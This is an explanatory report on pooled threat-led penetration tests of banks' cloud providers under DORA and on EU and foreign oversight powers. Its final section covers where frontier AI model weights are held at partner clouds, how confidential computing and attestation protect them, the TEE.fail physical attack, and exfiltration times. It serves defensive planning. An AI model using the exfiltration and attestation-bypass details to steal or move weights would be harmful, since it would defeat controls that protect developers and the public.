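The pool agreement can settle both points. Each bank's lead should be able to stop the attacks on that bank, while the German bank's lead and the hyperscaler's senior contact should each be able to stop everything. The attack should resume only when both of them and the test manager at the European Central Bank (ECB) agree. Under the ECB's guide, a bank should agree a pause with the test manager, but the guide is not binding. A lead who sees real payments failing should stop the attack first and call the test manager afterwards.

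If the hyperscaler's defenders work out that the intrusion is a test, the control team can propose ways to continue in secret, which the test managers must approve. As a last resort, the testers can finish that scenario openly with the defenders. The lead authority must agree to this in advance, and the time spent working openly counts towards the twelve-week minimum. If the test is still secret at the banks, their defenders need not be told. The rules do not specify whether weeks when the test is suspended count towards the minimum, so the four extra weeks in this pool's calendar are a useful reserve.

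### Sharing the findings

The control team leads tell the defenders about the test once the attack phase is over. The testers deliver their report within four weeks. By the tenth week, the defenders must add what they detected, with log entries as evidence, and both sides must have replayed the attack together. They then hold a joint exercise on weaknesses from the test and on anything the testers could not try.

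The ECB's framework lets a pool submit either one combined set of documents or a separate set for each bank. Separate sets with a common part would suit these banks best. The common part covers the first scenario and goes to all three banks and the hyperscaler. The second and third scenarios concern each bank's own staff and settings, so each bank's results go only to that bank and the authorities. The hyperscaler should receive only the parts of those results it needs to repair its own service.

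The replay can follow the same division. The hyperscaler's defenders and the testers go through the first scenario with a few people from each bank, and each bank then holds its own session on the other two scenarios. This requires four sessions within the ten weeks, so the pool should book the testers' time before the attack starts.

According to the explanatory notes in the European Commission's rules, the designated bank, here the German one, should provide the lead authority with all the necessary documents. A competitor would then be handling reports on how to break into the Maltese and Swedish banks. Those two banks should either ask the ECB to accept their parts of the documentation directly or send them through the German bank in encrypted form. The ECB has a reason to agree, since the rules limit access to information about the test to people who need it.

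Under the ECB's framework, an authority that observes a test receives at least the scope document, the summary, the repair plan and the attestation. A combined summary would therefore show the Swedish authority the Maltese bank's weaknesses, which it does not need to see. The test managers can ask for versions of the reports without sensitive information, and the banks should offer these to the observers before being asked.

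### A flaw that exposes customers outside the pool

The first scenario might reveal that the forged tokens work for every customer in the region, not just for the three test accounts. A hospital on the same cloud would then be at risk from a flaw that its staff do not know about and cannot repair.

The rules forbid testers to disclose results without authorisation, so they cannot warn the hospital themselves. Under the European Central Bank's guide, a control team should share a critical weakness immediately if it puts the tested bank in imminent danger, and under the ECB's framework the team can start repairs during the test. Both documents are written with the tested firms in mind, and neither specifies who should warn the provider's other customers.

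Only the hyperscaler can identify and reach every customer affected by such a flaw, so the pool agreement should oblige it to act. A reasonable clause would have the testers report the flaw to the hyperscaler and the three leads within an hour, and then stop using it. The hyperscaler would begin the repair the same day. It would also search its logs for signs that anyone else had used the flaw, and warn any customer who may have been harmed or needs to act. To keep the test secret, it could pass the flaw to its engineers without naming the source.

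The banks should suspect a problem if the hyperscaler describes the flaw as "resolved" but cannot say how long it existed or whether anyone searched the logs. If the hyperscaler refuses to include the clause, the banks can't force it to inform the hospital, but they can still give the lead authority the full finding, which the summary has to contain anyway.

### Repair plans for flaws the banks cannot repair

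Each bank must submit a summary and a repair plan within eight weeks of the lead authority confirming that the test reports are complete. If a bank has a different supervisor for its other affairs, that supervisor also receives the plan. For every finding, the plan describes the weakness, its root cause, the repair and its expected completion, and the risk of leaving the weakness unrepaired. It also names the staff or functions at the bank responsible for the repair.

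These requirements do not fit a flaw in the hyperscaler's identity system. The banks cannot repair the flaw and may not know its cause, which the hyperscaler's engineers have to find in their own code and logs. The rules do not require the hyperscaler to submit a plan, so the three banks may give different dates for the same repair in their own plans, or write only that "the provider will resolve the issue".

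To prevent this, the hyperscaler can write one annex that all three banks attach to their plans. The annex would state the cause, the repair, the completion date and how the banks can check the result. The rules do not require such an annex, so the banks need the pool agreement to require it at least three weeks before their plans are due.

Each bank then adds the measures it can take itself and names the person responsible. For the forged tokens, the Swedish bank might flag logins that have no matching entry in its own records and limit what a single administrator can change. Its supplier manager would track the hyperscaler's repair and report any delay to the board. If the hyperscaler misses the repair date, the bank still has some protection, and its supervisor can see what the bank did while it waited.

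Retesting the same weakness would be the best proof that the repair works, but the rules do not require a retest before the attestation. The banks could ask to repeat the first scenario six months later, limited to the three test accounts. The testers would already know the route and need only a few days, which makes the hyperscaler more likely to accept, particularly if the agreement already includes the repeat.

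### What the attestation records

When the process is complete, the lead authority issues the attestation to the three banks. The rules provide no attestation for the hyperscaler, so a hyperscaler that advertises itself as "TLPT-certified" after a pooled test is claiming a certification that does not exist.

The attestation gives the dates of the test, the number of days the attack lasted and the functions in scope, including any that were left untested. It also names the other financial firms and the outside providers that took part. A bank that wants to keep its membership of the pool private should therefore be careful about whom it shows the document to.

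To judge the test, a director or supervisor needs the summary, which has to list the attack paths, the leg-ups, the detections and the flags that the testers did and did not reach. The hyperscaler's name on the attestation shows only that the company participated, not whether the testers got past its support desk or what its defenders noticed.

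## Using supervisors' direct powers over critical providers

A bank can test a provider's systems only as far as the provider agrees. Under Articles 31 to 44 of DORA, EU authorities designate the technology providers that finance depends on most and examine them directly, regardless of the bank's contract. Their examiners can enter a provider's buildings and demand documents that customers rarely see. They can recommend a test attack on the provider's systems but can't order one.

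### Which providers the authorities oversee

The three European Supervisory Authorities choose the critical providers together. Article 31, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets four criteria:

- how badly a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services;
- how important the financial firms that rely on it are;
- how far those firms' critical functions depend on it, directly or through subcontractors;
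- how hard it would be to replace.

Because of the third criterion, a hyperscaler can count as critical to a bank that has never signed a contract with it, if the bank's payment software runs on the hyperscaler's cloud.

*Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025), the European Supervisory Authorities' guide to the process, breaks the four criteria down into 11. The authorities first apply the six numerical criteria to the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. They then apply the other five, which require judgement, to the remaining providers.

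These powers do not cover some important suppliers. The authorities cannot designate as critical a financial firm that sells technology to other financial firms, a provider that serves its own corporate group, or a company that serves only domestic firms in one EU country. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, is also excluded because central banks already oversee it.

Each critical provider has a Lead Overseer, the agency among the three that is responsible for examining it. The choice depends on the total assets of the provider's financial customers, not on how much they spend on the provider. If the banks that use a provider have total assets of €900 billion, the insurers €500 billion and the investment firms €300 billion, the European Banking Authority (EBA) takes the lead. The choice matters less in practice than the law suggests, because the three agencies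 have run their oversight through one joint team since October 2024.

The first list of critical providers appeared on 18 November 2025. It names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they supply everything from core infrastructure to business and data services. The authorities must update the list every year, but no second one seems to have followed by early December 2026. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), published on 3 December, still gives the 2025 total. A critical provider must tell its financial customers that it has been designated, so a bank should have that notice on file and does not have to rely on the list.

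A provider based outside the EU must have a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of its designation as critical, or financial firms may no longer use it. For the first 19 designated providers, that period ended in November 2026.

No company that mainly develops AI models is on the list. Business Quarter and Seyfferth (2026), in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, both reported that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 thought such developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight team, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Any provider can apply for designation without waiting to be selected, and the authorities must decide within six months.

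### What the examiners can see

A joint examination team does the daily work on each provider. Its members come from the three agencies and from the supervisors of the provider's financial customers, so an ECB examiner who knows a bank may help examine that bank's cloud provider. National cybersecurity authorities can join too.

Each year, the team assesses the provider's risks and drafts a plan of examinations. The provider then has 15 days to explain how the plan could affect customers not covered by DORA, such as hospitals, and to suggest ways to limit any harm.

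The examiners have four tools, which become steadily more intrusive.

1. In ongoing monitoring, they hold meetings with the provider and collect regular reports, including reports on its security tests.
2. In an information request, they ask for particular documents. The provider may decline a simple request, as long as any answer it gives is not misleading. It must answer a request made by formal decision.
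3. In a general investigation, they examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, and can ask for records of telephone and data traffic. They may investigate one provider in depth or compare several on the same risk.
4. In an inspection, they enter the provider's premises and can seal rooms or records. They normally give notice, but may arrive without it if a warning would make the inspection ineffective.

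Supervisors can use these powers to get much of the information that a bank struggles to obtain. The Lead Overseer can demand the full reports of the provider's own red team, audit findings, incident reports and information about subcontractors. If an examiner had asked Microsoft in 2022 for the age of every active signing key and received a complete list, the examiner should have noticed the key used in the 2023 intrusion.

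Repairs can take much longer than the examination. Suppose an inspection ends on 31 March 2027. The Lead Overseer must adopt its recommendations within three months, by the end of June. The provider then has 60 days to respond, until late August. The authorities' guide allows about three to six months for simple repairs and up to two years for complex ones. A difficult repair to an identity system might therefore not be finished until mid-2029, two years after the recommendations, and the bank needs its own protection until then.

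### Whether the Lead Overseer can order an attack

Article 33(3)(g) of DORA requires the Lead Overseer to assess a provider's arrangements for "the testing of ICT systems, infrastructure and controls". The Lead Overseer therefore judges how the provider tests itself. DORA does not give it the power to order or run a threat-led test on the provider.

Article 35 lets the Lead Overseer request information, investigate, inspect, ask for progress reports, and "issue recommendations on the areas referred to in Article 33(3)", which include testing. The Lead Overseer can therefore recommend that a provider hire outside testers for a covert attack on its identity system, but the provider may decline if it explains why.

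Article 39(4) of DORA is a weak basis for testing live systems. Under that paragraph, inspections cover "the full range of relevant ICT systems, networks, devices, information and data", which a lawyer could read as letting an examiner probe a live system. But the paragraph defines only what an inspection covers, and the article's list of what inspectors may do on site contains only entering premises and sealing premises or records. An attack that tricks employees and uses stolen logins on a system shared with thousands of customers would need a much clearer legal basis. Where DORA provides for threat-led tests, it does so explicitly. Article 26 requires banks to carry them out, and Article 30(3)(d) requires the bank's contract to oblige the provider to take part.

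The authorities' guide supports the narrower reading. It never mentions threat-led or penetration tests. It lists "information security testing reports" among the documents a provider submits, alongside organisation charts and audited accounts. It describes inspections as a way to understand the provider's practices, processes and equipment, and to check whether the information it has reported is reliable. The guide has no legal force, as EBA's *ESAs publish guide on DORA Oversight activities* (2025) points out, so the authorities could change their approach, but they would still need a power that the regulation does not contain.

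A recommendation might also leave the provider more freedom than a bank would like. According to the guide, the overseers state the outcome they want and a deadline, and decide case by case how much detail to add. For example, they might recommend that the provider be able to detect forged tokens within an hour, without mentioning outside testers. The provider could then build an alarm, test it with its own staff and report success. That would be an improvement, but nobody would have attacked the system without the defenders' knowledge.

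Even a covert test carried out on the Lead Overseer's recommendation would not replace the tests that the provider's customers must undergo, unless the banks and the provider organised it under Article 26 and a TLPT authority approved and attested it.

### What a refusal costs the provider

DORA attaches different consequences to obstructing an examination and to rejecting its results. People who describe the regime as "fines of 1% of turnover" often miss this distinction. The daily penalty is meant to make the provider give access to its files and premises and report on its progress. It does not apply to a provider that refuses to follow a recommendation.

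| What the provider does | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Declines a simple information request | No penalty; the Lead Overseer can repeat the request as a formal decision |
| Ignores a formal request, or answers only part of it | Daily penalty |
| Obstructs an investigation or inspection in the EU | Daily penalty; if it opposes an inspection, supervisors may also make banks end their contracts |
| Rejects a recommendation and gives a sufficient explanation | Nothing; the Lead Overseer closes the case |
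| Rejects a recommendation with a poor explanation, or does not reply | The Lead Overseer names the provider publicly; supervisors may then act through the banks |
| Does not send a progress report that the Lead Overseer has requested | Daily penalty |
| Reports truthfully that it has not made the repair | No daily penalty; supervisors may act through the banks |

Before it imposes a penalty, the Lead Overseer must give the provider at least 30 days to comply and a chance to respond to the findings. The daily penalty can be up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year. It continues until the provider complies, for six months at most.

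A provider with a worldwide turnover of €73 billion a year has an average daily turnover of €200 million, so the penalty can reach €2 million a day. Over six months, or about 182 days, that would total €364 million. For any provider, the maximum is about 0.5% of annual turnover.

The maximum penalty depends heavily on whose turnover counts. The authorities aim to designate the parent company as the critical provider where they can. If they designated a European subsidiary with a turnover of €7.3 billion instead, it could owe at most about €36 million. A very large group might be willing to pay that to keep an embarrassing document private, although the Lead Overseer must normally publish the penalty.

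Under "comply or explain", the provider has 60 days to accept a recommendation or give its reasons for refusing. If it does neither, or its reasons are poor, the Lead Overseer must publish the provider's name and the nature of the problem, unless publication would do disproportionate damage or seriously endanger the markets.

Supervisors apply the remaining pressure on the provider through the banks that use it. They tell the banks about the risks behind the recommendation, which the banks must take into account. If a supervisor thinks a bank has not done enough, it warns the bank that it may take a decision in 60 days. As a last resort, it can order the bank to stop using the service until the provider has dealt with the risk, or to end the contract. The order is addressed to the bank, which then has to find somewhere else to run its payments.

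### Offices and engineers outside the EU

Three of the large cloud providers on the list have American parents, and many of the engineers who run their identity systems and control planes work in the United States. Article 36 allows the Lead Overseer to act there only if it can't achieve its aims through the provider's EU subsidiary or on premises in the EU. An inspection must also be necessary and directly related to services for EU financial firms, the provider must consent, and the foreign country's authority must not object.

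Even with consent, the examiners have fewer powers abroad. They can enter premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who are willing to talk, but they cannot seal rooms, summon the provider's representatives or demand records of telephone and data traffic.

Because an inspection in Seattle requires the provider's consent, a provider that refuses one is probably not breaching DORA, and the daily penalty would not apply. The Lead Overseer would have to work from the documents it had, record what it could not examine, and take those gaps into account in its recommendations.

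Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers "could still be limited" even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. This doubt is well founded for physical access and interviews, but less so for documents. The authorities expect the EU subsidiary to have the authority and technical means to obtain information from the rest of the group, to make the relevant staff available, and to employ managers who can commit the company. They can therefore obtain a document written in Seattle by sending a formal request to a subsidiary in Dublin or Luxembourg, which would risk the daily penalty if it refused.

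This leaves a gap for banks, because examiners can read the procedure for approving an engineer's access to customer data, wherever the engineer works, but can sit with an engineer in Seattle and watch the procedure in use only if the provider agrees.

### The first year of oversight

The EBA's website lists an event titled *The first two years of DORA Oversight*. Those two years include a good deal of preparation, since the authorities set up their joint team in October 2024 but had no critical providers to examine until November 2025. The first full year of direct oversight was therefore 2026.

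Very little is public about what the examiners did that year. When the authorities announced the first list, they promised to keep engaging with the providers during "upcoming examination activities". The plans go only to the provider and the authorities involved, and the recommendations are not public. Business Quarter's account of the Paris conference mentions no completed inspection, finding or penalty.

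That silence is weak evidence that the examiners found nothing. If they planned their work early in 2026 and inspected a provider in the summer, they could have issued recommendations in the autumn and still be waiting for a reply in December. Warnings to banks from their own supervisors would be a better sign of activity. A bank that has heard nothing about its hyperscaler by early 2027 should ask its supervisor, which must inform it of any risk behind a recommendation.

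Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported a call for the authorities to "act on poor patching by big tech". The Lead Overseer's powers suit this task well. Article 35 expressly mentions the roll-out of patches and updates as a subject for recommendations. Examiners can also measure the problem from records, without a simulated attack. They can ask each large cloud provider how many days passed between the discovery of a serious flaw and its repair, then compare the answers.

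### Authorities in the United Kingdom and the United States

British law comes closer to letting an authority order a threat-led test of a provider. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a provider as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK's financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then make rules for the provider, demand information and commission expert reviews.

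The regulators' rules, which took effect on 1 January 2025, require a designated provider to test how well it would cope with severe but plausible disruption and to rehearse its response to incidents. A provider could meet these requirements without a covert attack, for example by simulating the loss of a data centre and practising how it would inform its customers.

But the Act also lets a regulator direct a designated provider, in writing, to do or stop doing something, a power that has no equivalent in DORA. As the Act is worded, a direction could require the provider to host a threat-led test, and the Bank of England already has a method for this in CBEST, its own testing scheme. A provider would probably challenge a direction that put its other customers at risk, so the regulator would need to limit the scope carefully. If the provider disobeyed, the regulator could censure it publicly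 or restrict its services to financial firms.

Supervisors can use these powers only over providers that the Treasury has designated, and it had designated none when the rules took effect. The Treasury designates providers through published regulations, so a bank can easily check whether its own provider is covered, and should do so before relying on the regime.

In January 2026 the European Supervisory Authorities and the three British regulators signed a memorandum on cooperation in overseeing critical providers, Business Quarter reported. The memorandum cannot give the EU authorities the British regulators' power of direction, but if a British regulator had a hyperscaler tested, the EU authorities would have an established channel for requesting the results.

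In the United States, the federal banking agencies can examine a provider's services to banks without first designating the provider as critical. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank outsources a service covered by the Act, the agencies can examine that service as if the bank performed it on its own premises. The Act does not mention penetration tests.

Whether an American agency could have a provider attacked in a test therefore depends on what it could require of a bank. US examiners usually review the security tests a bank has arranged rather than attacking the bank themselves. They would probably examine a cloud provider in the same way, which would make the examination similar to DORA's oversight. One advantage of the American system for customers is that banks using an examined provider can generally obtain a version of the examination report. Under DORA, a bank hears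 about the risks from its supervisor but has no right to the recommendation itself.

### Whether access is enough

DORA's last resort, ordering banks to leave a provider, is least credible against the critical providers it was written for. The authorities designate a provider as critical partly because it is hard to replace. Before ordering banks to leave, supervisors must consider whether leaving would endanger the banks' own operations, and must give them enough time to move. As the provider's lawyers will know, moving the payment systems of dozens of banks off a hyperscaler could take years and might be riskier than the weakness that prompted the order.

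Because the recommendations are secret, providers are under even less pressure to act on them. If a provider accepts a recommendation and then makes slow progress, the delay is not automatically made public. Its customers may know that a risk exists, but they cannot easily compare it with the risks at another provider.

The counterargument is that supervisors' access can change how a provider behaves even without penalties. An engineer who has to list every signing key for a supervisor may find a forgotten one before the examiner does. A manager who knows that an outsider will read the red team's report has a reason to fix the problems it describes. Providers also have a commercial reason to avoid being named, since a public statement that one of them ignored EU supervisors would help its competitors.

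The Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation of Microsoft offers some support for this. The board could not compel Microsoft to answer or penalise it, yet it obtained enough information to write the main public account of the intrusion and to criticise the company's security culture in detail. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft had just suffered a serious breach that affected the US government, and the board published its conclusions. The Lead Overseer will usually be asking in private about breaches that have not happened.

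There is little evidence from DORA itself. The cloud provider quoted by Eurofi described its designation as a gradual change after years of preparation. That could mean that the provider had already improved its security in anticipation of oversight, or that oversight required little that it was not already doing. The examinations are confidential and have run for only a year, so it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

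Access will probably help supervisors most in finding weaknesses that already appear somewhere in the provider's records, such as old keys, late patches or excessive permissions. It will help much less in finding weaknesses that nobody has noticed, such as a support engineer who would reset a password for a convincing stranger.

An amendment to DORA could fill this gap by allowing the Lead Overseer to require a critical provider to commission a threat-led test, perhaps every three years. The risk to other customers would justify limiting the test's scope, but it is a poor reason to deny the Lead Overseer this power.

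The authorities could find out how far their present powers go, without waiting for an amendment, by recommending an independent covert test to each of the large cloud providers. By agreeing, a provider would concede that such a test is possible. Any provider that refused would have to explain why in writing, and would risk being named if its reasons were poor.

### How a bank can use the overseers

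A bank has no right to demand an inspection, but it can influence what the examiners look at. When supervisors find serious problems with a critical provider while supervising its customers, they tell the overseers. So if a hyperscaler rejects a bank's request for a provider-side test, the bank should give its supervisor the written refusal and explain what remains unexamined.

The bank will get further with precise questions than with a general complaint. For the payment system, it could suggest these:

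- When did anyone last try to forge a login token without warning the defenders, and how long did they take to notice?
- How old is the oldest signing key still in use, and which customers' accounts could it open?
- How many support engineers can reach customer data without a second person's approval?
- Which weaknesses has the provider's own red team reported more than once?

The Lead Overseer can demand answers to all four. The bank may never see them, because the overseers share what they learn with its supervisor, not the bank. But if an answer leads to a recommendation, the supervisor must tell the bank about the risk, and the bank can change the scope of its next test to reflect it.

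The two routes can also interfere with each other, because an inspection of the provider's identity team during a bank's covert attack would alert the defenders and spoil the test. Before an inspection starts, the Lead Overseer has to notify the authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers, so the bank's test manager can probably find out the dates without telling the examiners about the test.

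Under DORA, once the Lead Overseer has adopted its yearly plan for a provider, other supervisors may take "measures concerning" that provider only with the Lead Overseer's agreement. This rule probably does not give the Lead Overseer a veto over a threat-led test, because the test is legally a test of the bank. This is less clear for a pooled test, where the main target is the provider's own identity system. The bank directing the pool should ask its TLPT authority to settle this before the provider hires the testers, because a dispute between two authorities during the attack would be very hard to keep from the defenders.

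## Establishing who can reach frontier model weights in a partner cloud

An AI developer that wants its hosts (the cloud companies whose machines store or run its weights) tested needs the same kind of inventory as the bank. The developer has to list every copy of the weights and everyone who could read or change one. This is harder than tracing a payment, because copies of one model may run in dozens of data centres owned by several companies, some of which sell competing models.

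A person can use a model without having its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them send requests to models including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it could not have shut off a stolen copy of the weights, which a thief can run anywhere and without safeguards.

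### Rented machines and managed services

A developer can rent machines in a cloud and run them itself. Its own engineers then install the software, hold the logins and decide who may open the storage, as with the bank's payment system.

In a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, the cloud company runs the model and sells access to its own customers. According to AWS's documentation, the Bedrock team owns the accounts that hold the models, copies each delivered model into them, and gives the model's developer no access. This keeps customers' prompts away from the developer, but it also prevents the developer's security staff from watching those accounts for intruders.

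A cloud provider can also offer a model whose weights are held elsewhere. When Microsoft began offering Claude through its Foundry service in November 2025, Anthropic's documentation described the models as running on Anthropic's own infrastructure, with Azure handling access and billing. The service was then in preview, and the arrangement may have changed since. Anyone drawing up an inventory should therefore ask who operates each service and where it runs, rather than infer this from a product page.

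### Where the models run

Anthropic's hosts are unusually well documented because the company listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* lists Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Azure, and Anthropic's own service as the ways customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model. A version for US national security work runs in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor its use. The report describes some other models as "internal-only" and does not name their hosts.

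*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports from the share prospectus that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI develops the rival Grok models, supplies capacity in two data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Lena Park, writing for Forkast, lists the Colossus 1 site in Memphis among Anthropic's sources of computing power.

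Anthropic also leases Google-designed chips from a financing company. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists their reported locations as data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. A developer that leases chips may control more of the system than one that rents virtual machines, but someone else may still own the building and employ the technicians.

These contracts show where weights could go, not necessarily where they are. Nick Patience (2026), a technology analyst, noted that Anthropic might cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, and that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another, Nscale, still lacked financing. Hosts can also drop out quickly, so an inventory made in December could be wrong by summer. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for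 one and March for the other.

Even the public record of suppliers has gaps. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships, of which both sides named only four. The prospectus never names Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. That contract appears only in Akamai's filings.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had announced large computing contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, and in July 2025 it had added Google to its public list of companies that process customers' data, so it had at least these five cloud providers. Google runs its Gemini models mainly in its own data centres, so for most copies Google is both developer and host.

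| Developer | Machines it rents, leases or owns | Services operated by others | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX capacity; leased Google chips | Bedrock and Vertex AI; the current arrangement on Azure is unclear | Which sites hold weights; where it trains each model |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google capacity, as announced by the end of 2025 | Azure OpenAI | Which host holds which model |
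| Google | Its own data centres | Gemini on some customers' own premises | Which staff can reach the weights |
| SpaceXAI | Its own clusters | Grok on Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds, from 2025 | How the two clouds store the weights |

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went to serving Claude's customers, and most of the rest went to research and development. A list of public services doesn't show where that research and development takes place.

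### The path of one weight file

Suppose a developer trains a model whose weights fill two terabytes. During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips. They are unencrypted there because the chips cannot calculate with encrypted numbers at a useful speed. Every few hours, the software saves a snapshot to the host's storage, which encrypts it. The developer usually controls the encryption key through the host's key service.

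The final snapshot becomes the master copy. The developer sends encrypted copies to each data centre that will serve the model, and every group of chips there decrypts a copy and keeps it in memory while answering requests. With 40 data centres and 100 groups of chips in each, 4,000 decrypted copies would exist at once.

The developer then delivers the model to a second cloud company to offer through its managed service. That company stores its own copy under its own keys and loads it onto its own servers. From this point the developer depends on the contract and on whatever that company reports.

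| Stage | Encrypted | In the clear | Whose administrators could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Snapshots in storage | Chip memory | The developer's; the host's, if they can get past the controls on the machines or keys |
| Master copy | In storage and in transit | Only when someone opens it | A few of the developer's; the host's, if they can use the key |
| Serving fleet | In storage and in transit | Chip memory, for months | The developer's; the host's, at every site |
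| Managed service in a second cloud | In storage and in transit | Chip memory, for months | The second host's; often none of the developer's |

The last column shows who has a possible route to the weights, though that route may be well guarded. AWS, for instance, states that its current servers give its staff no way to log in to a customer's virtual machine or read its memory. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine this claim.

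Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. A second employee must approve access, only devices that Anthropic manages can log in, and administrators with special privileges must log in again every hour. Limits on outgoing data slow a theft. A thief could copy the two-terabyte weights file in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days at ten megabits per second.

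Most of these controls stop people who come in through Anthropic's own logins and devices. Several, such as the rule against storing weights outside approved locations, also rely on the cloud's own systems for enforcement. An intruder who controlled the host's identity system or network might be able to get around them, as the 2023 theft of Microsoft's signing key suggests. Anthropic does not publicly explain which controls would still work in that case. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in its August report without saying which six.

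### Confidential computing for AI chips

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the chips are using them. The processor and the AI chip set up a sealed area that the host's hypervisor and administrators can't read. Nvidia's H100 was the first widely used AI chip to offer this, and its successor, Blackwell, extended the protection to the links between chips.

The developer needs proof that the sealed area is genuine before sending anything there. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. In a check called attestation, the developer's key server verifies the signature and fingerprint, and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both are correct. If a host's engineer changed the software to copy the weights, the fingerprint would change and the weights would stay encrypted.

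Attestation protects whoever holds the key. In a managed service where the host runs the key server and writes the serving software, attestation may keep out other customers and most of the host's employees, but it does not protect the developer from the host. The developer would have to hold the key and approve each version of the software to get that protection.

Physical access is the best-known weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to recover the secret keys used for attestation. They showed that the attack could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's chips. The chipmakers generally don't promise protection against such attacks. A host's technician could carry one out, but a remote hacker couldn't, because it requires physical access to the server.

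Attestation also does not prove where a machine is, so a genuine chip in the wrong building can pass the check. A flaw in the approved software could leak the weights from inside the sealed area, and so could a developer's employee who can approve a bad version. Protection differs between Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, so a developer that uses all three has to examine three designs.

### RAND's security levels and the developers' promises

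The scale that companies use for weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). An early version of the research counted 40 distinct ways to steal weights, as VentureBeat reported in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. RAND then defined five security levels (SL) by the attacker each one should withstand:

- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets;
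- SL3: criminal groups and insiders;
- SL4: the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies;
- SL5: the same agencies' top-priority operations.

Developers have since tied these levels to what their models can do. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or chemical weapons and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 before models can automate research, but it does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level alone.

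Anthropic calls its present protections ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Reducing the insider threat is a key goal of SL3, but ASL-3's scope excludes "sophisticated insiders" and state hackers who target the company specifically. A control team that reads "level 3" in a contract should check which scale applies.

The developers have promised little about hosts in particular. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI proposed that the industry keep weights encrypted until they reach an authorised AI chip, strengthen isolation between customers, and improve physical security in data centres. The post does not state what OpenAI's own hosts had agreed to. Google's framework covers Google's own models, so Anthropic cannot learn from it which Google employees could reach Claude.

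Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes its October 2024 plans to plant fake weights as an alarm and to hire outside testers to simulate insider attacks. Anthropic described the plans as non-binding, and they do not mention attacks by a cloud host's staff.

### The dispute over insiders at cloud partners

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. He pointed out that Anthropic had promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams" and had made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose data centres, he said, hold Claude's weights. He argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could give a team physical access to the machines and have the access records altered, and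 that a competent team could then extract the weights.

Habryka thought there was only about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. His main complaint was that the policy did not mean what it appeared to mean.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said Habryka's scenario was out of scope. The two answers are compatible, because a standard can apply everywhere without covering every attacker. Karnofsky also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft.

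The exclusion dates from May 2025. Anthropic argued that the few of its own employees who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much. But it defined sophisticated insiders as insiders who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka estimated that this definition includes 2,000 to 3,000 people if it covers hosts' employees. He and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

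Later in the exchange, Karnofsky said he had understood the exclusion to cover people authorised to access the weights themselves. On that reading, a technician who has physical access to the server but no such authorisation remains in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he had not followed all the details of how it vetted its partners' controls.

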